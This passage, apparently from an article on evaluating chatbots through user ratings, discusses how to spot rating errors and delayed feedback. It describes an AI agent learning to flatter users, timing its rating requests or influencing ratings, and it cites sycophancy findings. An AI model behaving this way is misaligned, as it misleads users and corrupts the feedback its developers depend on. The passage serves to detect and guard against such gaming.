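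The direction of the error suggests its cause. If exact judgments fall short of the predictions, the agent may have learned to flatter users or influence what they report. If they exceed the predictions, users may already have been giving the top rating, leaving them no way to report that a five-star dinner has got better. A shift towards lenient users would also make exact judgments fall short, so the evaluator should compare who rated each version. Choosing at random whom to ask, and when, prevents the agent from causing such a shift by timing its requests.

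### Asking again later

Asking users too early inflates some ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Delaying the rating works well when later events expose the chatbot's mistake, such as a flight it never booked.

It may do much less against flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more certain that they were right after reading sycophantic replies, and someone who still feels that way a week later will still think the advice was good. The experiments measured these views straight after the advice, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. For advice about a conflict between two people, the evaluator should also record something other than the user's opinion, such as whether the two are speaking again.

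Delayed ratings are also a poor training signal for a product that changes quickly, because with a month's delay, every rating describes last month's version. If the developer trains on them anyway, the agent may learn to influence them too, so the evaluator should keep a random group of users whose delayed ratings are never used for training.
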